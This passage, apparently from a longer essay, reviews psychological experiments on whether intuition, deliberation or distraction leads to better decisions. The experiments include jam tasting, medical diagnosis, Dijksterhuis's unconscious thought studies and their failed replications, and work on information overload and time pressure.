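The puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them. Someone who keeps thinking about the bat and the ball can find the answer and check it. Someone deciding whether to open a restaurant can't work out from the facts she has whether a competitor will move in next door. If she thinks longer, she may notice a risk she had overlooked, or she may only make more guesses. Failures of intuition on puzzles are good evidence that a confident first answer can be wrong, but we can learn little from them about whether deliberation would do better when nobody knows the answer yet.

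Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive*, process model, used a task somewhat closer to forecasting. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two imaginary shares, using the predictions of four experts. The screen showed how often each expert had been right in the past. In one problem, the experts looked like this:

| Expert's record | Share A | Share B |
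|---|---|---|
| 87% | good | good |
| 87% | good | bad |
| 76% | bad | good |
| 60% | bad | good |

The first expert favors neither share, the second favors A, and the last two favor B. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the second expert's advice should count slightly more than that of the last two combined, so A is the better choice. Take-the-best also picks A, while tallying picks B.

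Roughly half of the participants were told to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the rest to decide consciously and take their time. The first group averaged 5.6 seconds and made the better choice 87% of the time. The second averaged 9.2 seconds and reached 91%, so deliberation helped, but only by four percentage points.

Forst and Glöckner also tested which of several models best described each person's choices, speed and confidence. A network model best described 59% of people, a weighted sum 28%, and take-the-best or tallying only 13%. These proportions did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the network model, the experts and shares influence one another at the same time. A share that pulls ahead strengthens the influence of the experts who favour it, and this continues until the network settles on one share. People also answered faster when the experts' predictions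 fitted together well, even though the number of predictions never changed. That is hard to explain if they were adding up the evidence one piece at a time.

This suggests that telling people to deliberate may lead them to do the same thing more carefully rather than switch methods. It doesn't prove that intuition and deliberation are the same process. The fast group had no deadline or memory task, and they rated their own approach at 30 on a scale from −100 to 100, on the conscious side of the midpoint. Many of them were probably deliberating for less time. The participants also knew each expert's record, so they faced risk, not the uncertainty of an investor who must also judge whether a forecaster's past success means anything.

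### Giving reasons for a preference

The experiments most often cited against deliberation involve matters of taste. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, which expert tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while a control group answered unrelated questions. The control group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts', where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For the students who wrote down reasons, the average correlation was 0.11.

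In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every piece of information about every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did.

Wilson and Schooler propose a different explanation for each group. People often don't know why they like something, so when they look for reasons, they find ones that are easy to notice and put into words. A student may describe a jam as lumpy but have no word for what makes its flavour good. He then gives the lumps too much weight, and his preference changes to match his reasons. In a teaching video based on the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel give the example of someone who reads restaurant reviews because a friend will want an explanation, and ends up choosing on irrelevant details. Someone who rates every feature of every course, by contrast,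 finds some good and some bad points in each, so the courses all begin to look alike.

The weak point of these studies is that they use expert opinion as the standard. A student who prefers the jam experts ranked 44th to the one they ranked 1st isn't wrong about what he likes. Even in the course study, experts may value different things from the students who take the courses. And if giving reasons merely made people's ratings more erratic, the ratings would agree less with any standard, whether or not they had become worse.

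Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that analysing reasons might make a preference better informed, so they measured how satisfied people were with their own choices. Students picked a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Measuring satisfaction avoids the dispute about whose taste is correct, and it gives better evidence that analysing reasons can do harm.

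Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) found a similar effect when they could check people's judgements against real results. They asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in a national college tournament. Those who first listed reasons for their predictions picked fewer winners than those told not to analyse them, though one tournament provides few games.

Isler and Yilmaz found that giving reasons helped slightly on their puzzles, and they cite other studies in which it helped, made no difference or did harm. The effect may depend partly on the task. Someone who has to explain why the ball costs 10 cents may do the sum and notice her mistake, but a person explaining why he likes a jam has nothing to check his explanation against.

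### Feelings and expertise

In *Should I Go With My Gut?* (2011), Joseph Mikels and colleagues ran four experiments in which people made choices, such as which of several cars to buy, by focusing either on their feelings about the options or on the details. The best option was the one with the most good features. When there were many features, focusing on feelings led people to make better choices and to be more satisfied with them. But participants who deliberated after focusing on their feelings chose less well.

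This is some of the most direct evidence that attending to feelings can help with information overload. However, the participants had to rely on memory, while a real buyer can go back to the list of features. The researchers had also decided in advance which features were good, so a buyer taking notes could have found the best car by counting them. Similar choices appear in experiments on distraction, in which people do something else before they decide.

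The jam tasters and car buyers had no special skill. In *When Should I Trust My Gut?*, Erik Dane, Kevin Rockmann and Michael Pratt (2012) tested whether expertise makes intuition more useful on tasks that are hard to break into parts. In one study, students watched basketball shots and rated their difficulty, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. In the other, students judged whether designer handbags were genuine or fake. The researchers told some students to go with their first impression, and others to analyse what they saw and ignore their instincts. The experts in the handbag study were simply students who owned several designer handbags.

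In both studies, intuition did better relative to analysis among people with more experience. Experienced participants clearly outperformed novices when they judged intuitively, but not when they analysed. On average, though, experienced participants did about as well with analysis as with intuition. The experiments support trusting an experienced person's first impression when time is short, but give little reason to think that analysing would make her judgment worse. The handbag study is stronger because whether a bag is genuine doesn't depend on expert opinion.

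Owning a few handbags is a weak test of expertise, and the comparison also depends on how well people analyse. An authenticator who knows which stitching to examine might gain far more from 30 seconds with a bag than a student who likes the brand would.

### Doctors told to hurry

Doctors have much more training than those students, and a wrong diagnosis can kill. Many writers on medical error have blamed quick, intuitive judgement and advised doctors to slow down. Geoffrey Norman, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested this advice in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*. They gave 20 written cases to 204 Canadian doctors in their second year of specialist training. They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective.

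| | Quick | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 96 | 108 |
| Average time per case | 69 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Correct diagnoses | 44.5% | 45.0% |

Twenty extra seconds per case made almost no difference. In both groups, doctors spent about 17 seconds longer on cases they got wrong than on cases they got right, the same pattern as in chess.

This is good evidence against a general instruction to be careful, but it doesn't show that snap diagnoses are as good as considered ones, because a doctor can read a case and still deliberate about it in 69 seconds. The two groups also took part in different years, so the researchers did not assign doctors to them at random. Written cases also leave out the patient's appearance and manner, which may prompt many of doctors' gut feelings about real patients.

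In structured reflection, a procedure developed by Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues, a doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but that are missing. She does the same for alternative diagnoses before choosing one. In a 2008 study of 42 doctors in training, Mamede, Schmidt and Júlio César Penaforte found that the procedure improved diagnostic accuracy on complex or unusual cases but not on simple ones.

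Two years later, Mamede and colleagues showed how the procedure can correct a misleading intuition. They had doctors in training consider cases of certain diseases, then gave them new cases that looked similar but had different causes. When diagnosing quickly, second-year trainees misdiagnosed these lookalikes more often than other cases, apparently because the earlier disease came to mind. Structured reflection reversed much of this effect. First-year trainees did not show this bias, so a little experience had made trainees more easily misled by the resemblance.

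Guided reflection doesn't always help. Kathryn Lambe and colleagues (2018) tried it with medical students and found no effect on diagnostic accuracy. One possible reason is that students know too few diseases to think of a good alternative or to notice when an expected symptom is missing.

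## Experiments on choosing after a period of distraction

Some researchers give everyone the same few minutes before a choice and vary how they spend that time. One group thinks about the options, while the other works on something unrelated, such as a word puzzle. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported that people who did the puzzle chose better when they had a lot of information to weigh. The BBC and CNN passed this on as advice to sleep on big decisions, but other researchers had trouble repeating the result.

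### The theory of unconscious thought

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, define unconscious thought as thought about a problem while attention is elsewhere. For example, someone who can't choose between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday stops thinking about it, and a day later she suddenly realizes she will go to Tuscany. According to the theory, she kept weighing the two places without knowing it.

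The main argument for the theory is about capacity. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren cite estimates that consciousness processes 10 to 60 bits of information per second, while all human mental processes together handle about 11.2 million. They conclude that conscious thought can take in only some of the facts about a complicated choice. They add that it often weights those facts wrongly, as when people give reasons before choosing a poster. They say unconscious thought can use all the facts but can't follow exact rules, so it can't multiply 13 by 14 or strictly apply a €600 rent limit, which would rule out an apartment at €605 but not one at €595.

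The theory therefore predicts that conscious thought works well for simple choices and gets worse as information increases, while unconscious thought works about equally well for simple and complex choices. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren advise people to gather the facts carefully, stop thinking about them and wait for a gut feeling.

The theory needed evidence from actual choices, because the figure of 11.2 million bits is weak support for this advice. About 10 million of those bits belong to the visual system, and being able to process an image doesn't imply being able to weigh rent against location. Dijksterhuis (2004), in *Think Different*, had already conceded that great capacity is not necessarily useful, since some powerful computers do nothing but sort mail.

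### Apartments, roommates and cars

In the best-known version of the task, participants read 48 statements about four fictional cars, 12 for each car. One car might have good mileage, and another might have poor legroom. The best car has nine good features, two others have six, and the worst has three. The statements appear one at a time and then disappear. For the next four minutes, some participants think about the cars, while others solve anagrams, knowing that they will have to choose later. Then everyone picks a car.

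In Dijksterhuis's 2004 experiments, participants evaluated apartments or roommates. The experiments included a group that answered immediately. In two of the experiments, students rated each option, and he measured how much higher they rated the best one than the worst.

| Experiment | Immediately | After deliberation | After distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments, 63 students: gap between ratings | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
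| Apartments, 94 students: chose the best | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| Roommates, 145 students: gap between ratings | 2.08 | 2.72 | 3.15 |

The distracted students did best in all three experiments, but their advantage over those who deliberated was statistically significant only in the roommate experiment. It was not significant in the first apartment experiment, although Dijksterhuis and Nordgren later described it as significant. Dijksterhuis did not report a test of this difference for the second apartment experiment, but Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, calculated from his other figures that it could not have been significant.

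*On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) introduced a car-choice task. About 80 students chose between cars described by either four or 12 features. Those who deliberated usually found the best car with four features but did poorly with 12, while those who were distracted did about equally well with both. A second experiment, with 12 to 14 people in each of its four groups, found the same pattern in ratings of the cars.

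The researchers also questioned 54 shoppers leaving two Amsterdam stores and telephoned them a few weeks later. IKEA customers, who had mostly bought furniture, were happier with their purchases if they had thought less about them, while customers of a department store selling clothes and kitchen accessories were happier if they had thought more. But the shoppers, like the chess players, had decided for themselves how long to think, and some may have thought for longer because they couldn't find a sofa they really liked.

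### One choice per person

Groups of 20 or 30 are very small when each person makes only one choice. In the second apartment experiment, 16 of the 27 distracted students picked the best apartment, and so did 16 of the 34 who deliberated. If three of those 16 distracted students had picked another apartment, the two groups would have done about equally well. Students also differ in memory, concentration and interest in apartments, and random assignment can easily leave such small groups unequal in these respects.

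Suppose that half of all people choose the best car, whether they deliberate or are distracted. With 20 people in each group, the success rates will still differ by 20 percentage points or more in over a quarter of experiments. With 200 in each group, a gap that large will occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments.

Later results were mixed, as one would expect from such small experiments. *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008) repeated the car task with 98 Australian students and found the opposite tendency. Students who deliberated rated the best car 2.6 points above the worst, compared with 2.0 for those who answered immediately and 1.2 for those who were distracted, though the differences were not conclusive.

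In 2012, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn counted 55 published experiments. People chose better after distraction in 25 of them and after deliberation in four, and the other 26 showed no significant difference. In all but one of the studies that found an advantage for distraction, the people who deliberated did no better than chance. The advantage may therefore be due more to unusually poor choices after deliberation than to any benefit from distraction.

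### The supporters' conditions, tested on 399 students

In 2011 Madelijn Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, in this case including unpublished ones. They found an average advantage for distraction of about 0.22 standard deviations. If half of the people who deliberate choose the best car, an effect of this size means that roughly 59% of distracted people do. The advantage was larger under certain conditions:

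- Participants tried to form an overall impression of each option, knowing that they would have to judge the options later.
- The options had many features, which appeared briefly, grouped by option and with pictures.
- The distraction was a word search rather than anagrams, and the period before the choice was short.

These conditions could explain why other laboratories had failed to find the effect. But anyone who compares enough details across small studies will find some that coincide by chance with larger effects, so the conditions needed testing on new participants.

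*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 399 first-year psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run the original experiments. The experiment met every condition on the list. Each student chose once between cars and once between apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word search. About half of the students deliberated first. The table shows how often they chose the best option.

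| | After deliberation | After distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both choices | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| First choice only | 55.6% | 55.2% |

The 3.7-point difference across both choices was not significant. There was no difference in the first choices, which are the fairest comparison with the original experiments because each person in those experiments chose only once.

The new experiment is strong evidence against the large effects that supporters had reported. In six of their experiments combined, 62% of distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. The new experiment does not rule out a small benefit from distraction, because the margin of error on the 3.7-point difference is about seven points either way.

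A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To help tell these apart, Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor from the first choices:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if distraction has no effect ÷ probability of the results if it has the effect supporters expect

Nieuwenstein and colleagues based the expected effect on the six earlier experiments and got a Bayes factor of 7.8, meaning the results were nearly eight times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the expected one. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 89% sure that there is no effect. Someone who had given odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the effect should still favour it, but only by about 1.3 to 1. These figures depend on comparing no effect with a very large one. They acknowledge that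 the factor would have been lower if they had assumed that supporters expected a smaller effect.

### Large effects in small studies

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 results from published experiments with similar tasks, including their own, and drew a funnel plot. Each dot shows one result, with the size of the effect on the horizontal axis and the precision of the study on the vertical axis. Small studies scatter widely by chance, while large ones fall close to the true effect, so the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with unwelcome results go unpublished, dots will be missing from one side of the wide end.

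Of the 61 results, 45 were not significant, 12 significantly favoured distraction and four significantly favoured deliberation. All 12 favouring distraction came from small, imprecise studies, and the plot had few equally imprecise results on the other side. A standard correction for studies that seem to be missing added ten results and reduced the average effect from 0.15 to 0.02. The added results are guesses, so the experiment with 399 students is better evidence than the corrected average.

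In Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, Dijksterhuis objects that the meta-analysis would have reached a different conclusion if it had included all the earlier experiments. Nieuwenstein and colleagues had left out experiments on other tasks, such as creativity and lie detection, and some choice experiments that did not meet their criteria. According to the article, only one of the excluded choice experiments had reported an advantage for distraction. His objection doesn't affect the results from the 399 students.

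### Why distraction made no difference

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people make up their minds while reading about the options, and that those who then do a puzzle remember their choice while those who deliberate look for reasons to support it. The students' thinking times fit this explanation. Those who could stop deliberating whenever they liked took an average of 23 seconds, and those who had to continue for three minutes said they had needed only 37 seconds. Thinking time did not differ significantly between students who chose correctly and those who chose wrongly in either group.

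Another possible explanation for the early results is that people choose worse when they have to keep deliberating long after they have decided, which would make distraction look good only by comparison. According to Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, Dijksterhuis and colleagues chose four minutes of deliberation because most people in earlier tests said that three or four were enough. But the large experiment does not support this explanation. Students who had to deliberate for three minutes chose correctly 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for those who stopped when they were ready.

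The people who deliberated also had to work from memory, because the statements had disappeared. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren advise against making the final decision with a list of pros and cons, since it encourages conscious thought. But anyone with such a list could have found the best option by counting good features, as in the experiments on feelings and car buying.

### Distracted doctors

In 2010 Marieke de Vries and colleagues reported that distraction also helped with diagnosis. Clinical psychology students read two case histories, and those who then spent four minutes on a word puzzle made more accurate diagnoses than those who spent the time thinking. Several writers later recommended unconscious thought to doctors.

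Vadillo and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled the four studies they could find of clinicians and students making medical decisions. When they counted each independent group once, the average advantage for distraction was 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.43. The interval includes both the effect that Strick and colleagues had reported and a harmful effect, so the result gives doctors no good reason to distract themselves before making a decision.

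Dijksterhuis and colleagues had suggested that experts would benefit most from distraction. In the four medical studies, experts did slightly worse after distraction and novices slightly better. Neither effect was clearly different from zero, though the difference between them was significant. Mamede and colleagues found in one of these studies that doctors diagnosed complex cases better after structured deliberation than after distraction, but deliberation was not consistently better across all four. Family doctors in another study could think for as long as they wished but typically took seven seconds. They had probably reached most of their diagnoses while reading.

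### Later defences and doubts

Marlène Abadie and Laurent Waroquier defend a narrower claim in a review summarised in *Think, Blink, or Sleep on It* (2019) by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. They conclude that distraction tends to help when people form an overall impression or see all the information at once, and that deliberation tends to help when people can sort and count the features. The 399 students were told to form an overall impression, and distraction still did not help them significantly. But they saw the features one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether distraction helps when all the features appear together.

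*Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, statistically checks 534 test results from 44 articles on the theory. Of these, 64% were significant, but judging by their strength, only about 30% should have been, with a plausible range of 10% to 50%. This suggests that researchers reported their successes selectively. The check can't identify which findings are false, because the computer search that collected the results did not separate tests of the theory from incidental results in the same articles.

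### Distraction and expert recognition

The failed replications refute the claim that people reliably make much better complex choices after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberating for the same time. The students did about equally well after both, so the replications don't show that deliberation is better either. They also didn't test whether sleeping on a decision helps, because the breaks lasted only minutes, whereas the holidaymaker who settled on Tuscany took a day.

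Even the original results did not support snap judgements. The students who answered immediately, who came closest to following a first impression, did no better than those who deliberated. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren distinguish intuitions that follow a long period of unconscious thought, which they trust, from immediate ones, whose accuracy they leave open. They suggest immediate intuitions may be good when they come from experts, such as the art specialists who sensed that a statue bought by the Getty Museum was a fake.

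Expert recognition draws on years of practice and doesn't require unconscious weighing during a break. The Amsterdam students had no such experience to draw on, because the cars they were choosing between (the Hatsdun, Kaiwa, Dasuka and Nabusi) were invented.

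## Experiments that vary how much information people receive

Some researchers give people more cues, more options or less time, and measure how accuracy and confidence change. In most of the distraction experiments, by contrast, everyone saw the same facts, and the researchers varied what people did next.

"Too much information" can mean several things. Someone buying a flat may have 40 facts about each one, or 30 flats to choose from. Some of the facts may be irrelevant, such as the seller's hobbies, or redundant, such as the floor area in both square feet and square metres. The agent may also want an answer by noon. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. A later deadline helps a buyer who hasn't finished reading, but not one who is swayed by the seller's hobbies.

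### More cues and more confidence

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, the life history of a real young man in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how confident they were. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have got 20% right. The participants changed fewer answers with each stage, which suggests that many formed a picture of the man early on and fitted the later facts to it.

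*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies with similar results. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Experts on American college football predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They first saw six statistics about each team, such as its average yards gained. They then received six more at a time, up to 30, and made a new prediction after each batch.

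| | Accuracy with least information | Accuracy with most | Confidence with least | Confidence with most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life history (Oskamp) | 26% | 28% | 33% | 53% |
| Football (Tsai and colleagues) | 63% | 67% | 68% | 79% |

The football experts did become slightly more accurate, but their confidence rose nearly three times as much. In both studies the same people answered the same questions several times, so some of their extra confidence may have come from repeating an answer.

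Paul Slovic studied horse racing because he thought handicappers, who predict results from horses' past performances, do much the same work as investment analysts. Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described the unfinished research to a meeting on finance, and Big Al (2020), in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, quotes the main passage. Eight expert handicappers chose from a list of 88 variables the five they would most want when judging a race, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. They then judged races with each amount of information.

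On average, the eight handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40. Collins reports in *Additional information* that with five variables they picked 17% of winners in ten-horse races, where guessing would give 10%. With more information, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident as they received more variables.

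Accuracy hardly rose, perhaps because the extra cues had little to add, especially in Slovic's study, where the handicappers had already picked the five they thought most useful. Or the cues may have been useful, but people couldn't combine so many. Tsai and colleagues favour this second explanation, and conclude that people fail to allow for the mental limits that stop them from using extra information well. Slovic's results also give it some support. When the handicappers judged the same race twice, their rankings differed more if they had more variables. If they had ignored the extra variables, their rankings should have been as consistent as before.

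More information doesn't always inflate confidence. In one experiment, people estimated quantities by giving a range they thought contained the right answer. With more information they gave wider ranges and more accurate answers, so they became less overconfident. Asking for a range rather than a winner may encourage people to think about how wrong they could be.

### Why redundant evidence is persuasive

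Suppose three weather forecasters each get 70% of their daily rain predictions right, and make their mistakes independently. All three agree on only 37% of days, but on those days they are right 93% of the time. Someone who follows the majority every day is right 78% of the time.

Now suppose that two of the three forecasters secretly copy the third. All three agree every day, but they are right only 70% of the time. A listener who doesn't know about the copying, and has learned to trust unanimous forecasts, will be 93% confident every day. The copied forecasts make her more confident than independent ones would, although they contain less information.

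Amos Tversky and Kahneman called unwarranted confidence of this kind the illusion of validity. People feel sure of a prediction when the evidence for it is consistent, and evidence is often consistent because the cues overlap. A football team that gains many yards will usually score many points and keep the ball for longer. A fan who sees all three figures may feel she has three separate reasons to back the team, although together they give her little more evidence than one figure would.

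Markman adds another explanation for the football results. Some statistics about a team usually conflict with others, so having more of them makes it easier for people to pick the ones that support what they already believe. This would raise confidence even if the cues did not overlap. Neither explanation depends on people judging quickly, since a careful analyst can also count the same evidence twice or collect facts that support her first idea.

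### Irrelevant facts

Irrelevant facts can have the opposite effect and make people's predictions more cautious. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported this in 1981 and called it the dilution effect. In Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), 160 students predicted the average grade of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned nothing else about him. Others also read that he was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades.

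The researchers told all the students that the average grade was about 3.0, and to predict this if they had nothing useful to go on. They also told half the students that they would later have to discuss their judgements in a recorded interview. The other half expected their answers to stay anonymous. The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts |
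|---|---|---|
| Expected to remain anonymous | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expected an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The students who expected an interview thought in more complex ways, judging by the notes they wrote before predicting. This made little difference when they had only the study hours to consider, but when they also had the irrelevant facts, it led them to almost ignore how much Robert studied. They tried hard to find meaning in every fact. One decided that his short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. Tetlock and Boettger found the same pattern when students judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

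This is some of the best evidence that thinking harder can make people less selective about the information they use. But thinking harder can also improve judgment. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, people who expected to justify themselves predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and were less overconfident. The information they had was useful, so considering more of it helped.

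The irrelevant facts also made the students less confident, whereas extra statistics made the football experts more confident. This difference makes sense if confidence depends on how well the evidence fits together. An expert can combine thirty statistics into a story about a strong team, but it is hard to fit facts about tennis, honesty and short relationships into a story about grades.

Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of it to the rules of ordinary conversation. People usually mention things for a reason, so a participant who reads that Robert plays tennis may assume it matters. Tetlock and Boettger had warned their students that the information might not be useful to them, but a warning may not be enough to overcome this assumption. Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse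 the Dilution Effect* argues that irrelevant facts matter when they make a person seem a less typical member of a group. A hard-working student who also plays in a rock band may no longer seem like a hard-working student. If the extra facts fit the type, they may have no effect, or even make predictions more extreme.

A more serious objection is that nobody knew Robert's real grade. A student who moved her prediction towards the average may have improved it, if she had overestimated the importance of study hours to begin with. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on a task with objectively correct answers. They found the usual gap between judgements made with and without irrelevant evidence. But people were fairly accurate when they had both useful and irrelevant evidence, and overestimated the strength of the useful evidence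 when they saw it alone. Sanborn and colleagues think that people fill in what they haven't been told. Someone who knows only that Robert studies 31 hours a week may imagine that he is also clever and organised, and so predict too high a grade. Irrelevant facts would then make the prediction more accurate.

Experiments on basketball predictions give clearer evidence that extra information can do harm. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov ran four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional games. Everyone saw statistics such as the halftime score and the teams' win records, and half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, and the fans believed it helped them, but participants who knew the names were less accurate because they relied less on the statistics.

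One extra fact is too little to overload people, so the number of cues can't explain this result. The fans already had opinions about the teams, and the team names let them use those opinions. If the opinions came to mind as quick impressions, the experiment is evidence against trusting intuition, at least when good statistics are available.

### Running out of time

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) studied the effect of a deadline, first with a computer simulation and then with people. Their 1988 article based on this research became a standard reference on how people decide under time pressure.

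The simulation compared ways of choosing among two, five or eight options, each described by two, five or eight attributes. Full weighing, the most thorough method, multiplies each option's value on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. To measure effort, the researchers counted elementary operations, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or multiplying them. Full weighing took an average of 28 operations for two options with two attributes, and 400 for eight options with eight attributes. The researchers set deadlines of 150, 100 or 50 operations. If a method that evaluates options in turn reached the deadline before finishing, it selected the best option found so far.

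One of the problems they later gave to people shows how a deadline can change the ranking of methods. The person chooses one of four gambles, and the columns show what each gamble would pay in four possible outcomes. The last column gives the gamble's expected value, which is the sum of its four payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

| Gamble | 20% chance | 4% chance | 7% chance | 69% chance | Expected value |
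|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6.86 | $1.18 | $4.96 | $0.84 | $2.35 |
| B | $1.38 | $3.34 | $8.49 | $2.91 | $3.01 |
| C | $8.04 | $1.07 | $0.54 | $6.85 | $6.42 |
| D | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.71 | $8.47 | $6.12 |

Someone with enough time to calculate everything picks C, the best gamble. Someone who works down the table and runs out of time after two gambles has done eight multiplications and picks B, worth $3.01. Choosing at random would have been better, at $4.47 on average. Someone who looks only at each gamble's most likely outcome reads four payoffs and picks D, worth 30 cents less than C.

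The order of the gambles matters a good deal. If the unfinished calculation covers a random pair of gambles, it includes C half the time, and then it beats the simpler rule of looking at one column. But one time in six it covers only A and B. Averaged over all the pairs, it yields $5.75, less than the $6.12 from the simpler rule.

To compare the methods over thousands of random problems, Payne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each one achieved:

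relative accuracy = (value of the method's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

The next table gives some of their results for problems in which one option could be worse than another in every respect. The "best" choice is the one that full weighing would lead to if completed. Elimination by aspects discards every option that falls below a cut-off on the most important attribute, then on the next most important, and so on until one option is left.

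| Method | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 operations | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Add up the values, ignoring importance | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Use the most important attribute only | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

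Under the tightest limit, all three shortcuts beat weighing everything, which was left unfinished, but the best shortcut depended on the problem. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure it is usually better to learn a little about every option than a lot about a few. Weighing everything still scored 0.80 with 100 operations, so it was a poor method only under a very tight deadline.

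Payne and colleagues' program used the exact weights, so a shortcut could never do better than a finished calculation. The shortcuts' advantage therefore did not come from avoiding errors in estimated weights, as take-the-best's did in the simulations with real data.

### How people respond to a deadline

Payne and colleagues then gave 16 students at Duke University 40 choices among sets of four gambles like the one above. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit. In earlier tests, students with no limit had taken about 50 seconds. Boxes on a computer screen hid all the numbers, and each box opened only while the student held the mouse pointer over it. The software, called Mouselab, recorded which boxes the student opened, in what order and for how long.

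Students opened boxes an average of 17 times per choice with the time limit and 35 times without it. They spent about half a second on each box, down from two-thirds of a second, and spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome, 40% instead of 37%. They also seemed to compare the gambles one outcome at a time more often, instead of studying each gamble as a whole, but the change was small and just missed statistical significance. Another ten students, who had 25 seconds, worked faster but showed no such change. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their method only if that isn't enough.

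The students' accuracy under the time limit rose during the experiment until it about matched their accuracy without one. On the same scale as the simulation, they scored 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it in the first 20 choices, and 0.63 with it and 0.61 without it in the last 20. Both practice and memory may have contributed to the improvement. Every set of gambles appeared twice, once with the limit and once without, so in the later choices students were often hurrying through gambles they had already studied at leisure.

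These students were also reading and comparing numbers throughout, so most of them were probably deliberating in a hurry.

### Using a few cues or combining many

Researchers who think intuition can cope with overload have proposed two explanations. One is that people use very little of the information, perhaps a single good cue, and avoid the work of combining the rest. The other is that automatic processes combine many cues at once, much as people recognise a face without checking each feature in turn. In Dijksterhuis's theory, unconscious thought also combines many facts, but only during a break from the problem.

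Choices can reveal which method a person is using if the problems are well designed. In this invented example, four features of a flat are worth 5, 4, 3 and 1 points to a buyer:

| | Flat X has | Flat Y has | Most important feature | Counting features | Weighing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | the 5-point feature | the 4- and 3-point features | X | Y | Y |
| Second pair | the 5-point feature | the 3- and 1-point features | X | Y | X |

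A buyer who picks Y and then X chooses as if she had weighed everything. If she consistently does this in a couple of seconds over many pairs, she can't be relying on either of the simpler rules.

Glöckner and Betsch, in *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, argue that Mouselab itself made people appear to use simple rules. Someone who has to open 20 boxes one at a time must search step by step and remember what she has seen, even if she could have taken in the whole table at a glance. One of their three experiments showed all the information openly, and another used Mouselab with various time limits. When nothing restricted their search, people extremely quickly made choices that matched a full weighted sum. The third experiment repeated this result with more complex problems. Glöckner and Betsch say that it also ruled out the main alternative explanations, such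 as people using more complicated shortcuts.

Step-by-step models also predict that more information always takes longer to process. *Decisions beyond boundaries* (2012) tested this by adding and removing information, and found that people could decide faster with more of it. One possible explanation is that people take in the cues as a pattern, which an extra cue may make clearer. This explanation also fits the success of Forst and Glöckner's network model, since their participants saw all the experts' predictions together.

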